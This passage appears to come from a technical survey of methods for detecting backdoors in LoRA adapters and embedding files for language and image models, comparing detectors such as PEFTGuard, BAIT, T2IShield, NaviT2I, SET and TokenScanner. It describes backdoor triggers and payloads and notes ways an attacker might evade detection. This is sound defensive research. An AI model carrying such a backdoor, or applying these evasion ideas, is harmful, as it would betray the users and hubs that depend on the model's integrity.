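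Its account of the added requests is also inconsistent. In the main experiment, a large change in the output counts as evidence of a real trigger. In a second experiment, on five models with triggers such as "SpyL4bb", the real triggers were the more stable ones. That experiment tested whether the method could pick the original triggers from a list of known strings, so it doesn't show that the method can find an unusual string unaided.

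BAIT, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, tries each token in the model's vocabulary as the possible start of a payload. If a model has learned to write "Click this link for more information" after a trigger, then "Click" alone may make the rest unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT scores each starting token by how probable the model's continuation is. It recovers the payload but not the trigger, though the payload alone may be enough for a hub to reject a file. The search takes longer with a larger vocabulary, and it assumes a fixed payload, so it would not suit the insecure-code backdoor.

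### The blind TrojAI tests

Developers who test a detector on their own poisoned models can tune it to suit those models, even unintentionally. TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tried to prevent this. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and the standards agency NIST ran them offline on models the teams could not see, then gave the teams their scores.

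However, they did receive example models from each round, so they could learn what kind of attack to expect. Reese and colleagues report the following AUCs for trigger inversion and related methods in rounds with more than one such entry.

| Test round | Lowest team result | Highest team result |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
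| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The April 2024 round used the same collection of Llama 2 models as Bhasin and colleagues. BAIT was one of the two entries in the last row, and it also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round without adjustment. The other entry, from the research organisation SRI, measured how strongly a model had memorised particular sequences. Its result supports Microsoft's idea that memorisation can reveal a backdoor, although neither team had to find a backdoor triggered by a topic.

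These perfect scores apply only to strong backdoors. NIST had included a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later ran the best detectors on 12 models that had failed this requirement. The four detectors that had scored 1.00 in the original test had widely varying results on these weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to random guessing. Weaker backdoors had mattered much less in an earlier question-answering round, where the median AUC fell by less than 0.05.

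An attacker may not need a trigger that works 95% of the time. Someone who can send thousands of injections to a security filter could do serious damage even if only half got through, as happened with some of Lelle's weaker adapters. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, but they warn that detectors easily become too specialised in the examples from one round. A hub would have no examples from an unknown attacker.

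## Experiments that inspect weights without running the model

A checker can inspect an adapter's weights without a list of possible trigger phrases or a guess about the payload. Poisoned training examples change these weights, and three studies have tested whether a checker can recognise the change. The studies differ greatly in how much of the file they use. Lelle reduces each adapter to one number, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce it to 20, and the classifier in *PEFTGuard* can take more than a billion as input.

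### A classifier that reads the full weight change

*PEFTGuard*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, multiplies each pair of thin matrices to get the full weight change, ΔW = BA. The size of ΔW doesn't depend on the adapter's rank, so one classifier can handle adapters of different ranks. The experiments on Llama 2 7B used the changes to the query and value attention matrices in all 32 layers, which make 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the matrices, condenses them, and a small neural network then labels the adapter clean or poisoned.

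In a test on adapters for sorting news, the classifier was right 98% of the time. When the developers replaced its filters with simple averaging, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The difference between clean and poisoned adapters apparently lies in the pattern of the numbers, which averaging removes.

The classifier learns from labelled examples, so the team built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters. Most of them are in sets of 250 clean and 250 poisoned adapters that share a base model, task and training method. The classifier trains on 80% of a set and is tested on the remaining 20%, so most of the reported accuracies are each based on about 100 adapters.

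Every poisoned adapter was trained on data in which 5% of the examples contained a trigger. Some triggers were rare words, such as "cf" or "tq", and others were fixed sentences. Two other kinds, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style, had no fixed wording. The payloads included a wrong label for a film review, the answer "idiot", and toxic replies.

On Llama 2 7B, *PEFTGuard*'s accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% for every combination of task and trigger. It was equally high on six other base models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B, each with its own classifier. MNTD, the best earlier method in the comparison, examines a model's internal response to a set of queries. Its accuracy was 88% on film reviews but only 51% on adapters for general instructions, where *PEFTGuard* scored 100%. *PEFTGuard* also needed fewer examples than PADBench provides. It reached 97% accuracy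 with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200.

### Unfamiliar adapter types and triggers

A hub can't control how its users train their adapters, so a detector also has to work on adapter types missing from its training set. *PEFTGuard* trained a classifier on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on four variants.

| Adapter type | Difference from LoRA | Attack success rate | Accuracy after training on LoRA | Accuracy after training on the same type |
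|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA | Stores the base model in fewer bits | 80% | 100% | 99.7% |
| LoRA+ | Trains B faster than A | 64% | 99.0% | 100% |
| DoRA | Treats the size and direction of weights separately | 79% | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| AdaLoRA | Redistributes the rank among matrices during training | 11% | 50.0% | 100% |

The classifier failed on AdaLoRA, with an AUC of 0. The weights of clean and backdoored adapters therefore did differ, but in the opposite direction from the one the classifier had learned. The developers suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank is responsible, but they did not test this.

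The backdoors in the AdaLoRA adapters had an attack success rate of only 11%, yet a classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters made no errors. It may therefore detect the effects of poisoned training data even when the backdoor doesn't work. Catching failed attacks might be useful to a hub, but a benign adapter trained on data with many wrong labels could conceivably show similar traces. PADBench includes no such adapters, so it can't test this.

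A classifier trained on rank-256 adapters was still right 96% to 100% of the time on adapters with ranks from 8 to 2,048. Classifiers did much worse on kinds of trigger they hadn't been trained on. The next table shows the results for classifiers trained on one kind of trigger in news-sorting adapters and tested on the other three.

| Trigger in the training set | Accuracy on the same trigger | Accuracy on the other three | AUC on the other three |
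|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 50% | 0.66–0.72 |
| Fixed sentence | 98.3% | 54–64% | 0.85–0.97 |
| Sentence structure | 99.3% | 57–95% | 0.83–0.99 |
| Biblical style | 100% | 50% | 0.72–0.85 |

Half the adapters in each test were clean, and PADBench uses the same clean adapters for all four triggers. A classifier that had learned to label those correctly but was only 50% accurate must have labeled nearly all the poisoned ones clean. The AUC shows that the poisoned adapters still tended to get higher scores, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them but also wrongly flagged more clean ones.

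The developers raised accuracy on the fourth kind of trigger to between 90% and 95% by combining the other three kinds in one training set, using a training method that pushes clean and poisoned examples apart, and averaging the weights of three classifiers. Accuracy was 90% when the fourth kind was rare words. With only two kinds in the training set, the same procedure was 50% to 59% accurate on unusual sentence structures. A hub would therefore need a varied collection of attacks, and a real attacker's trigger might still not resemble any of them.

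### Five statistics from each attention matrix

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose in advance which properties of the weights to measure. Their method starts from the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a weight change as a sum of simple changes:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term in the singular value decomposition responds to one input direction, v, and pushes the output in one direction, u. Its singular value, σ, gives its strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 terms per matrix. If a backdoor mainly links one trigger to one reply, it might need only one strong term, while an ordinary skill might use many.

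For each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one layer, the researchers calculate five statistics:

- The top singular value, σ₁, is the strength of the strongest term.
- The Frobenius norm, √(Σσᵢ²), measures the overall size of the change. It equals the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in ΔW.
- The energy share, σ₁ / Σσᵢ, is the strongest term's share of the total.
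- The entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσᵢ, is high when the terms are equally strong and low when a few dominate.
- The kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when most entries are close to the mean and a few are far from it.

For a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 8, so the largest value's energy share is 4/8 = 0.5. The other shares are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy of the four shares is about 1.21, with terms of roughly 0.35, 0.35, 0.26 and 0.26. The table compares this matrix with three others.

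| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Energy share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4.69 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| 4, 3, 0.5, 0.5 | 5.05 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| 7, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 7.03 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

Kurtosis depends on the individual entries of a matrix, so singular values alone do not determine it. For example, kurtosis is 1 when half the entries are 1 and half are −1, and 5 when eight of ten entries are 0 and the other two are 3 and −3.

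Five statistics from four matrices make 20 numbers per adapter. The researchers put them on a common scale and fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀))

The first version of the paper reported 97% accuracy. The later version used a separate detector for each of three models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Each detector correctly classified every adapter in its own test set of 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters.

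The researchers measured how well each of the five statistics separated clean from poisoned adapters by itself, averaged over the four matrices, and found that none was sufficient.

| Statistic | AUC, Qwen | AUC, Llama | AUC, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Energy share | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
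| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The shape of the weight change distinguished poisoned adapters much better than its size, which was a poor indicator. The best statistic differed between models. The detector relied most on the value matrix for Qwen and on the query, key and output matrices for Llama. A statistic can get a high AUC here whether poisoned adapters have higher or lower values, so a high AUC for energy share doesn't by itself confirm that backdoors concentrate the singular values.

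The test adapters closely resembled the ones used to fit the detector. The clean ones came from different random samples of four of the same eight datasets. The poisoned ones had the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. The perfect scores therefore show that the detector recognises new copies of familiar attacks. It could do far worse on an unfamiliar trigger, since *PEFTGuard* did badly when trained on one trigger and tested on another.

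In one case, the strongest term revealed the payload. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared the output direction of that term, taken from the output matrix in Llama, with the model's tokens and listed the 20 best matches. A token from the "HACK" family ranked about fifth on average with 5% poisoning and between ninth and tenth with 3%. It was usually missing from the list with 1% poisoning and always missing for clean adapters. A checker could read such a list without running the model, but a payload made of common words would be harder to notice.

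### One number for the spread of norms

Lelle applied weight inspection to the security-filter adapters from his probing experiments. Each of them changes seven matrices in each of Qwen 1.5B's 28 layers, three of them feed-forward matrices, for a total of 196. For each matrix, with d rows and k columns, he calculates a normalised norm:

n = ‖ΔW‖ / √(d × k)

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm. Dividing it by √(d × k) gives the typical size of a single entry, which makes large and small matrices comparable. The suspicion score is the standard deviation of the 196 values of n, so it is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others. Calculating it takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

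Poisoning increased this spread because it added most to matrices that already had large norms. The norms of the feed-forward matrices grew by 1.9% to 2.9% on average and those of the attention matrices by 0.4% to 1.4%. Before poisoning, two of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer had larger norms than any attention matrix.

On four clean and 30 poisoned adapters, the AUC was 1.0. In units of 10⁻⁴, the clean scores ran from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119. The gap between the two groups is therefore 0.010, about a third of the 0.028 range of the clean scores, although Lelle describes it as about ten times their spread.

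He had tried 19 statistics on these adapters and reported the best. The result is still unlikely to be luck, since a meaningless statistic would rank all four clean adapters lowest only once in about 46,000 attempts. However, the adapters all had the same task, clean data and training settings, so the clean scores varied much less than they would on a hub.

An adapter trained with five poisoned examples also scored high, although its trigger never worked. Its score of 1.101 was above both the threshold of 1.052 and the average for adapters with 20 poisoned examples. Like the AdaLoRA result, this suggests that weight inspection may detect poisoned training data whether or not the backdoor works. This was only one adapter, though, and random variation between training runs could have contributed to its score.

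### Other base models and other ranks

The result did not carry over to larger or different models.

| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC, spread of norms | AUC, average norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On Qwen 7B, the random seed affected the score more than poisoning did. All adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.00 × 10⁻⁵, while all those trained with seed 42 scored between 6.23 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. A clean adapter with seed 42 therefore looked more suspicious than any poisoned adapter with seed 1. Poisoning raised the average score by about four standard deviations of the clean scores on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of a standard deviation on Qwen 7B.

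Inspecting the weights failed on the 7B adapters even when the backdoor was strong. Adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples had an attack success rate of 96%, yet their average score was the same as that of the clean adapters. Some of the other poisoned adapters had only three poisoned examples, and their backdoors hardly worked. The best of the 19 statistics had an AUC of 0.70 and caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. Lelle concludes that a checker has to rely on probing for this model.

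The average norm's perfect AUC on Llama is weak evidence. There are 20 ways to choose three adapters out of six, so a meaningless statistic has a one in ten chance of separating the groups perfectly in one direction or the other. If all 19 statistics were meaningless, about two would be expected to do so by chance. Four did, but three of those were averages of the same norms, so they were bound to agree to some extent.

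On Qwen 1.5B, the spread of norms separated clean from poisoned adapters at three ranks, but the scores shifted so much with rank that a threshold from one rank was useless at another. The scores in this table are in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Rank | Clean scores | Poisoned scores | Result with the rank-16 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | Misses all 3 poisoned adapters |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | Catches all 30 and flags no clean adapter |
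| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | Flags all 3 poisoned and all 3 clean adapters |

A hub can read an adapter's rank from its settings file and apply a threshold calculated from clean adapters of the same rank, if it has them. The learning rate and training length probably affect the norms too, but Lelle varied neither, and a stranger's adapter may not come with a reliable record of them.

*PEFTGuard* was much less affected by changes of rank, but it also needs a new classifier for any base model with matrices of a different size. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters and found that the base model affected the statistics more than a backdoor did. All three methods therefore require a hub to collect or train example adapters for each base model it supports.

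### Why the studies disagree about singular values

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the concentration of singular values was informative, but the size of the weight change was not. Lelle found nearly the opposite. His norm statistics had AUCs of 0.89 to 1.0, compared with only 0.52 to 0.64 for measures of concentration such as the top singular value divided by the average. He writes that his results "decisively" reject the idea that a backdoor appears as one dominant direction.

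The two studies disagree less than that suggests. Entropy also measures concentration, and in Lelle's adapters it had an AUC of 0.81 across all matrices and 0.92 in the feed-forward ones. It was lower in poisoned adapters, as expected from the other study. Entropy can fall while the energy share stays the same, as in the example above, where the singular values change from 4, 2, 1, 1 to 4, 3, 0.5, 0.5. Poisoning may have strengthened several of the leading terms in his adapters without making the first one stand out.

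His low AUCs are also imprecise. Each of the four clean adapters accounts for a quarter of the compared pairs, so a single unusual one can move the AUC by up to 0.25. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.6 from four clean and 30 poisoned adapters has a standard error of about 0.14, so the true value could easily be 0.8, as the other study found for energy share.

Several differences between the experiments might account for whatever disagreement remains.

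| | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Layers examined | Layer 21 | All 28 |
| Matrices examined | Four attention matrices | Four attention and three feed-forward matrices per layer |
| Payload | Apparently "HACKED" | "Benign", one of the filter's two normal answers |
| Advertised tasks | Eight datasets, including mathematics, coding and questions | One security filter |
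| Clean adapters, including test files | 450 per base model | 4 |

The choice of layer could matter because an average over many layers may hide a change that is strong in only a few. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined four measures into a score from 0 to 1 for how separable clean and poisoned adapters were. The score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. Their adapters may also have been unusual. They write that they applied LoRA at layer 21 and call it "the finetuned layer", which suggests that each adapter changed only that layer. The whole backdoor would then have to fit into four matrices, and might well dominate them.

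The backdoors in the security filter seem to have been mainly in the feed-forward matrices. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on 30 triggered prompts and replaced the output of selected matrices with the output from a clean adapter. Doing this for one type of feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the output of the value attention matrices never brought it below 47%. He compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one, but Liu and colleagues also found their backdoors mostly in the feed-forward changes. A detector that examines only attention matrices would miss most of such a backdoor, and would have nothing to examine in an adapter that changes only feed-forward matrices. *PEFTGuard* avoided this problem in its tests because most of the test adapters changed only the matrices it examined.

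The payload is another possible explanation. An adapter that writes "HACKED" has to push the model toward a word it would otherwise almost never use, which might require a strong new direction. The poisoned security filter only has to choose "benign" more often, an answer its clean training already teaches it to produce. Neither study varied the payload to test this.

The training data could explain why norms worked in one study and not in the other. Adapters for mathematics, coding and film reviews probably change the base model by very different amounts, so a rise of 2% or 3% from poisoning would be hard to see among them. The same rise is easy to see among security filters that are otherwise identical. If this explanation is right, norms would do badly on a real hub, where adapters vary even more.

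None of these explanations has been tested directly, but rank can be ruled out because both studies used 16 in their main experiments. A simple next step would be to calculate the 20 statistics for layer 21 of the security-filter adapters. If the singular values were concentrated there, averaging over layers would be the likely cause of the disagreement. If not, the payload or the training data would be more likely.

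### How many false alarms a small test can miss

A test with no false alarms sets only an upper limit on how often false alarms occur. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of clean adapters, the chance that it flags none of n independent test adapters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean adapters tested without a false alarm | Highest false positive rate still plausible |
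|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 5.8% limit applies to each model in the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Even the 53% limit doesn't strictly apply to Lelle's study, because he again set his threshold at the highest of the four clean scores. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of exceeding that threshold.

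These limits also assume that the adapters on the hub resemble those in the test. Setting a separate threshold for each base model and rank requires even more clean adapters for testing. A hub that supported 20 base models at four ranks would have 80 combinations, and showing a false positive rate below 1% for each would take almost 24,000 clean adapters in total. An attacker who knows how a detector works can also try to train an adapter that avoids it, though this may make the backdoor less effective.

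If poisoned files are rare, most of a detector's alarms would be false, even if it had fewer false positives than Liu and Zhang's image check. For example, if 100 of a hub's 100,000 adapters are poisoned, a detector that catches 97% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones would flag 97 poisoned adapters and 1,998 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 97 | 3 | 100 |
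| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | **2,095** | **97,905** | **100,000** |

Fewer than one in twenty of the flagged adapters would be poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, and confirming a rate that low would require testing about 3,000 clean adapters.

The detector could still save a lot of work as a first filter. Lelle's main probe set needs 1,260 short runs per adapter, so testing the whole hub would take 126 million runs, while testing only the flagged adapters would take about 2.6 million. However, the probes would not be run on the three poisoned adapters that the detector missed.

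## Experiments on checking image embeddings and image adapters

An embedding file may hold a single vector, so it has no matrix changes for *PEFTGuard* and similar detectors to inspect. The images made with it are also harder to judge than a security filter's one-word answer, because a checker has to decide what each image shows and whether the prompt asked for it.

### Comparing a learned vector with the vocabulary

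Nearest-token decoding is a check that takes little compute and requires no image generation. The checker calculates the cosine similarity between the learned vector and every token vector in the base model's lookup table, then lists the closest tokens.

Suppose vectors had only three numbers, with "mug" at (1, 0, 0), "cup" at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "dog" at (0, 0, 1). Three embedding files are all labeled as teaching the model a particular mug.

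| Learned vector | Similarity to "mug" | Similarity to "cup" | Similarity to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1.5, 0) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| (1, 0, 3) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| (1, −2, −2) | 0.33 | −0.13 | −0.67 |

The first vector fits its description. The second is close to "dog", so a checker should generate some images with it. The third isn't close to any word, so the checker learns nothing from it.

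Real files can easily produce the third result. Textual Inversion can produce any vector that recreates the training pictures, and its formula doesn't keep that vector near an existing word. Words are also sparse in the embedding space. If directions in 768 dimensions were random, the best match among about 49,000 unrelated tokens would typically have a similarity of only 0.15. Real token vectors aren't random, so a checker would need many clean embeddings to learn which values are normal.

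A close match can mislead too. Makers usually start training from the vector of a related word, and the trained vector may simply have stayed near it. The method also checks the vector before the text encoder combines it with the rest of the prompt. The Eiffel Tower embedding that produced a teapot when used with "on fire" could therefore decode to "tower" and look harmless.

It is still unknown how often nearest-token decoding would catch a backdoored file. The experiments on four detectors for image models (T2IShield, NaviT2I, SET and TokenScanner) measure other signals, so they give no detection rate for this method.

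### Attention maps

An image model starts with random noise and removes it gradually, often over 50 steps. At each step, a mechanism called cross-attention connects the picture to the prompt. For each position in the picture, it gives every token in the prompt a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token's weights across the picture form its attention map. For "a dog on a beach", the map for "dog" is usually strongest where the dog appears.

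Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, found that a trigger makes the maps of the other tokens resemble its own. Their simpler test measures how much the maps differ:

F = (1/L) Σ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

Here L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the map for token i, and M̄ is the average map. For a picture with two positions, the maps (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give F = 0.57, while (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) give F = 0.07. The test flags prompts with a low F. A second test uses a classifier, trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, to examine how the maps vary together.

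The team tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two attacks. Rickrolling changes the text encoder so that a lookalike character, such as a foreign letter resembling "o", triggers the payload. Villan Diffusion uses a LoRA adapter to plant a trigger word in the image generator. The simpler test caught 98% of Rickrolling prompts and 96% of Villan prompts, but a third of the prompts it flagged on the Villan models were clean. The classifier caught 95% of Villan prompts, and a fifth of the prompts it flagged were clean.

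The classifier detected 97% of prompts with "kitty", 83% of those with "anonymous" and all of those with the invented word "mignneko", so rare triggers were not consistently harder to detect.

Either test takes about a hundredth of a second per prompt, but can run only after the model has drawn the picture, which took 14 seconds on an older graphics card. To locate the trigger, Wang and colleagues split a flagged prompt in half and draw a picture from one half and then, if necessary, the other. They repeat this with a half that still gives a similar picture. The search took another 39 seconds. It would probably fail on a trigger that needs two separate words, because splitting the prompt could separate them, and the prompt would then be treated as a false alarm.

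### Masked words and scaled attention

NaviT2I (Zhai et al., 2025) masks the words of a prompt one at a time and measures how much each omission changes the activity of the image model's neurons early in image generation, adjusting for how much it changes the prompt's meaning. If one word has a far larger effect than the others, the method flags the prompt. Checking a ten-word prompt takes about ten early steps, compared with 50 steps to generate a complete image.

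Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturb cross-attention instead. Their method, SET, multiplies the attention scores S by a factor λ before converting them into weights:

R_λ = softmax(λS)V

V holds the information each token contributes, and softmax turns scores into weights proportional to e^score. The next table shows the first token's weight in two invented cases with two tokens each.

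| Scores of the two tokens | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 (normal) | λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 55% | 73% | 99.9% |
| 5 and 1, as a dominant trigger might have | 69% | 98% | 100% |

Weakening the scores changes the dominant token's weight more, and strengthening them changes it less. In real models, the direction of the difference depends on the attack. SET therefore learns from 1,000 clean prompts how the model normally responds to five values of λ, and flags prompts whose responses differ too much from the normal ones.

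Li and colleagues compared the methods on five attacks, using 500 triggered and 500 clean prompts for each. The T2IShield column gives the results of its classifier.

| Backdoor | T2IShield AUC | NaviT2I AUC | SET AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, lookalike characters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Villan Diffusion, trigger words | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BadT2I, poisoned training data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
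| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| IBA, a sentence structure | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

SET did best on the two difficult attacks, but its threshold worked less well than these AUCs suggest. It classified only about 65% of the EvilEdit and IBA prompts correctly, when guessing would get 50%.

SET was also very sensitive to the number of clean training prompts. Its average AUC was 0.95 with 1,000 prompts, but 0.62 with 800 and 0.45 with 1,200. Li and colleagues suggest that extra clean prompts can make the normal range too wide, but the AUC rose to 0.70 with 1,500 prompts, which looks more like instability. The chosen settings may also suit these five attacks in particular. The study gives no running time, but five disturbed runs and one normal run, each of five steps, would take 30 steps per prompt.

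### Results on personalisation backdoors

Liu and Zhang later ran several defences on the attack by Huang and colleagues, which uses a personalisation method to create a backdoor. Li and colleagues had not tested a backdoor of this kind. NaviT2I caught all 500 triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 10.6% of the clean ones. SET caught 32.6% of the triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 8.4% of the clean ones.

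One possible explanation is that a personalisation trigger behaves much like an ordinary noun. It adds an object to the image without changing the effect of the other words, so cross-attention may look normal. Masking the trigger removes the object, and NaviT2I can detect that change. But masking the new word of a harmless embedding would also remove an object, and the experiment doesn't show whether NaviT2I can distinguish the two cases. Liu and Zhang also classify this backdoor with those in complete models, so the result may not apply to separate embedding files.

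### Results on triggers made of ordinary words

The same comparison included several triggers made of common words. False positive rates were between about 6% and 11%.

| Backdoor | Caught by NaviT2I | Caught by SET |
|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit, which edits the attention matrices | 32% | 34% |
| MasqLoRA, object adapters | 52% | 18% |
| MasqLoRA, style adapters | 95% | 24% |
| BadT2I with a whole sentence as the trigger | 69% | 16% |
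| Adapters by Chen and colleagues, common keywords | 4% | 34% |

In Liu and Zhang's tests, SET's AUC on EvilEdit was 0.64, well below the 0.83 its developers reported. Liu and Zhang were promoting a competing method, but they gave every defence the same test prompts and 1,000 clean prompts to set its threshold.

T2IShield caught "kitty" easily, so common words alone do not explain the low detection rates. The payload may matter more, because a trigger that replaces the whole picture has to override the rest of the prompt, while "beautiful cat" only has to change one animal. Secret keywords, the other kind of trigger that Chen and colleagues used, did not evade detection more consistently. NaviT2I caught 47% of prompts containing them, and SET caught 22%.

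### From checking a prompt to checking a file

Like *LoRAScan*, the defences T2IShield, NaviT2I and SET check each prompt while the model runs. They can protect a website that generates images for its users, but to detect a trigger they need a prompt that contains it, which a hub checking a file doesn't have.

Most newer work still checks prompts. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a predictor on how the attention, the unfinished image and the noise estimate normally change between denoising steps. They flag prompts that depart from this pattern, so a checker still has to supply a prompt containing the trigger.

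A hub could run such a detector on a long list of prompts, but false alarms would accumulate. With a 10% false positive rate, 1,000 clean prompts would produce about 100 alarms for a clean adapter. The hub therefore could not reject every file that caused an alarm, and would have to look at the pictures from the flagged prompts or check whether those prompts had a word in common.

To judge a file by its pictures, a hub would need three additions:

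- **Candidate prompts.** These should include the activation word alone, the same word beside many common words, and any undeclared tags from the file's header. Lookalike characters need their own prompts.
- **Generated images.** The hub should draw each prompt with and without the file, starting from the same noise. It can store the base model's pictures and reuse them for other files. For an embedding file, the comparison prompt needs an ordinary word in place of the new one.
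- **A classifier of unwanted content.** It might look for nudity, gore or political symbols. A cat in place of a car would pass, so the hub also needs a program that compares each picture with its prompt.

Generating a picture takes 14 seconds on one graphics card, so testing 1,000 prompts would take almost four hours per file. Trying each of about 49,000 tokens once would take eight days and still miss triggers that need a particular combination of tokens. Lyu and colleagues rejected exhaustive prompt testing for adapters because it requires too much computation.

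Some files cannot be checked by generating pictures. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out that testing an adapter suspected of producing child sexual abuse material could itself create illegal images, so their team at the UK AI Security Institute looked for evidence in the weights.

### Scanning the vocabulary without drawing pictures

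TokenScanner, the method by Liu and Zhang, also tries every token, but stops before the model draws anything. It puts each token into four short templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures how strongly the adapter responds. For changes to the image generator, the token's score is:

S(w) = median of ‖ΔW_K h(w)‖ × ‖ΔW_V h(w)‖

Here h(w) is the encoded token, and ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the adapter's changes to the cross-attention key and value matrices. The median is over templates and layers. If the adapter also changes the text encoder, a second score measures how far this change moves the token's encoding.

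The scanner computes one number for the image generator by dividing the sum of the five highest token scores by the sum of the 20 highest. If all 20 are equal, the ratio is 5/20, or 0.25. If five tokens score 10 each and the next 15 score 2 each, the ratio is 50/80, or about 0.63. The scanner then compares this ratio with the ratios for clean reference adapters. A scan takes 0.4 seconds if it covers only changes to the image generator and 3.4 seconds if it also covers the text encoder, not counting the time to load the model.

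Liu and Zhang also measured how well the scanner finds the trigger. It ranked a token from the trigger first for 89.4% of the poisoned adapters and in the top five for 99.4%, so a hub could generate images for five candidate tokens instead of 49,000. They tested NaviT2I too, giving it a prompt containing the real trigger for each poisoned adapter. It still identified only 73% of those adapters and wrongly flagged 26% of the clean ones.

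The scanner generally detected rare tokens. It caught all 120 adapters with secret keywords and 96% of those with common ones. Its detection rate was lowest for Villan Diffusion, at 80%, although a trigger token was among the top five candidates for 98% of these adapters.

In a smaller test on two newer image models, detection got worse for one rare sequence, the trigger "pass=9071", because more than 900 neighbouring tokens also had raised scores. This makes the top 20 scores almost equal, so the ratio falls toward 0.25, as it might for a clean adapter. Comparing the top 1,000 tokens with the top 4,000 restored detection to 100%, but a hub would not know in advance which setting a file needed.

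An attacker could also put the trigger in fewer training examples. Liu and Zhang found that trigger tokens generally ranked lower when they appeared in a smaller share of the training prompts. Using fewer examples might also weaken the backdoor, and their main tests used only backdoors that worked well.

A legitimate activation word can also produce a strong response. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image adapters. Of the 13,224 with detailed training records, 12.4% used a rare word such as "sks" to call up their subject. Liu and Zhang found no false positives among clean adapters trained with the same settings as the poisoned ones, but a false positive rate of 10.95% among public adapters. Legitimate activation words may account for some of that difference.

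### Reading the subject from the weights

Africa and colleagues look for signs of what an adapter draws, so they don't need to know its trigger. They take the strongest term in the singular value decomposition of each cross-attention change and keep its output direction, u. They then train a simple classifier to match these directions to subjects. The input direction, v, depends more on the words that activate the adapter, so in the simplest case, changing the trigger leaves u the same.

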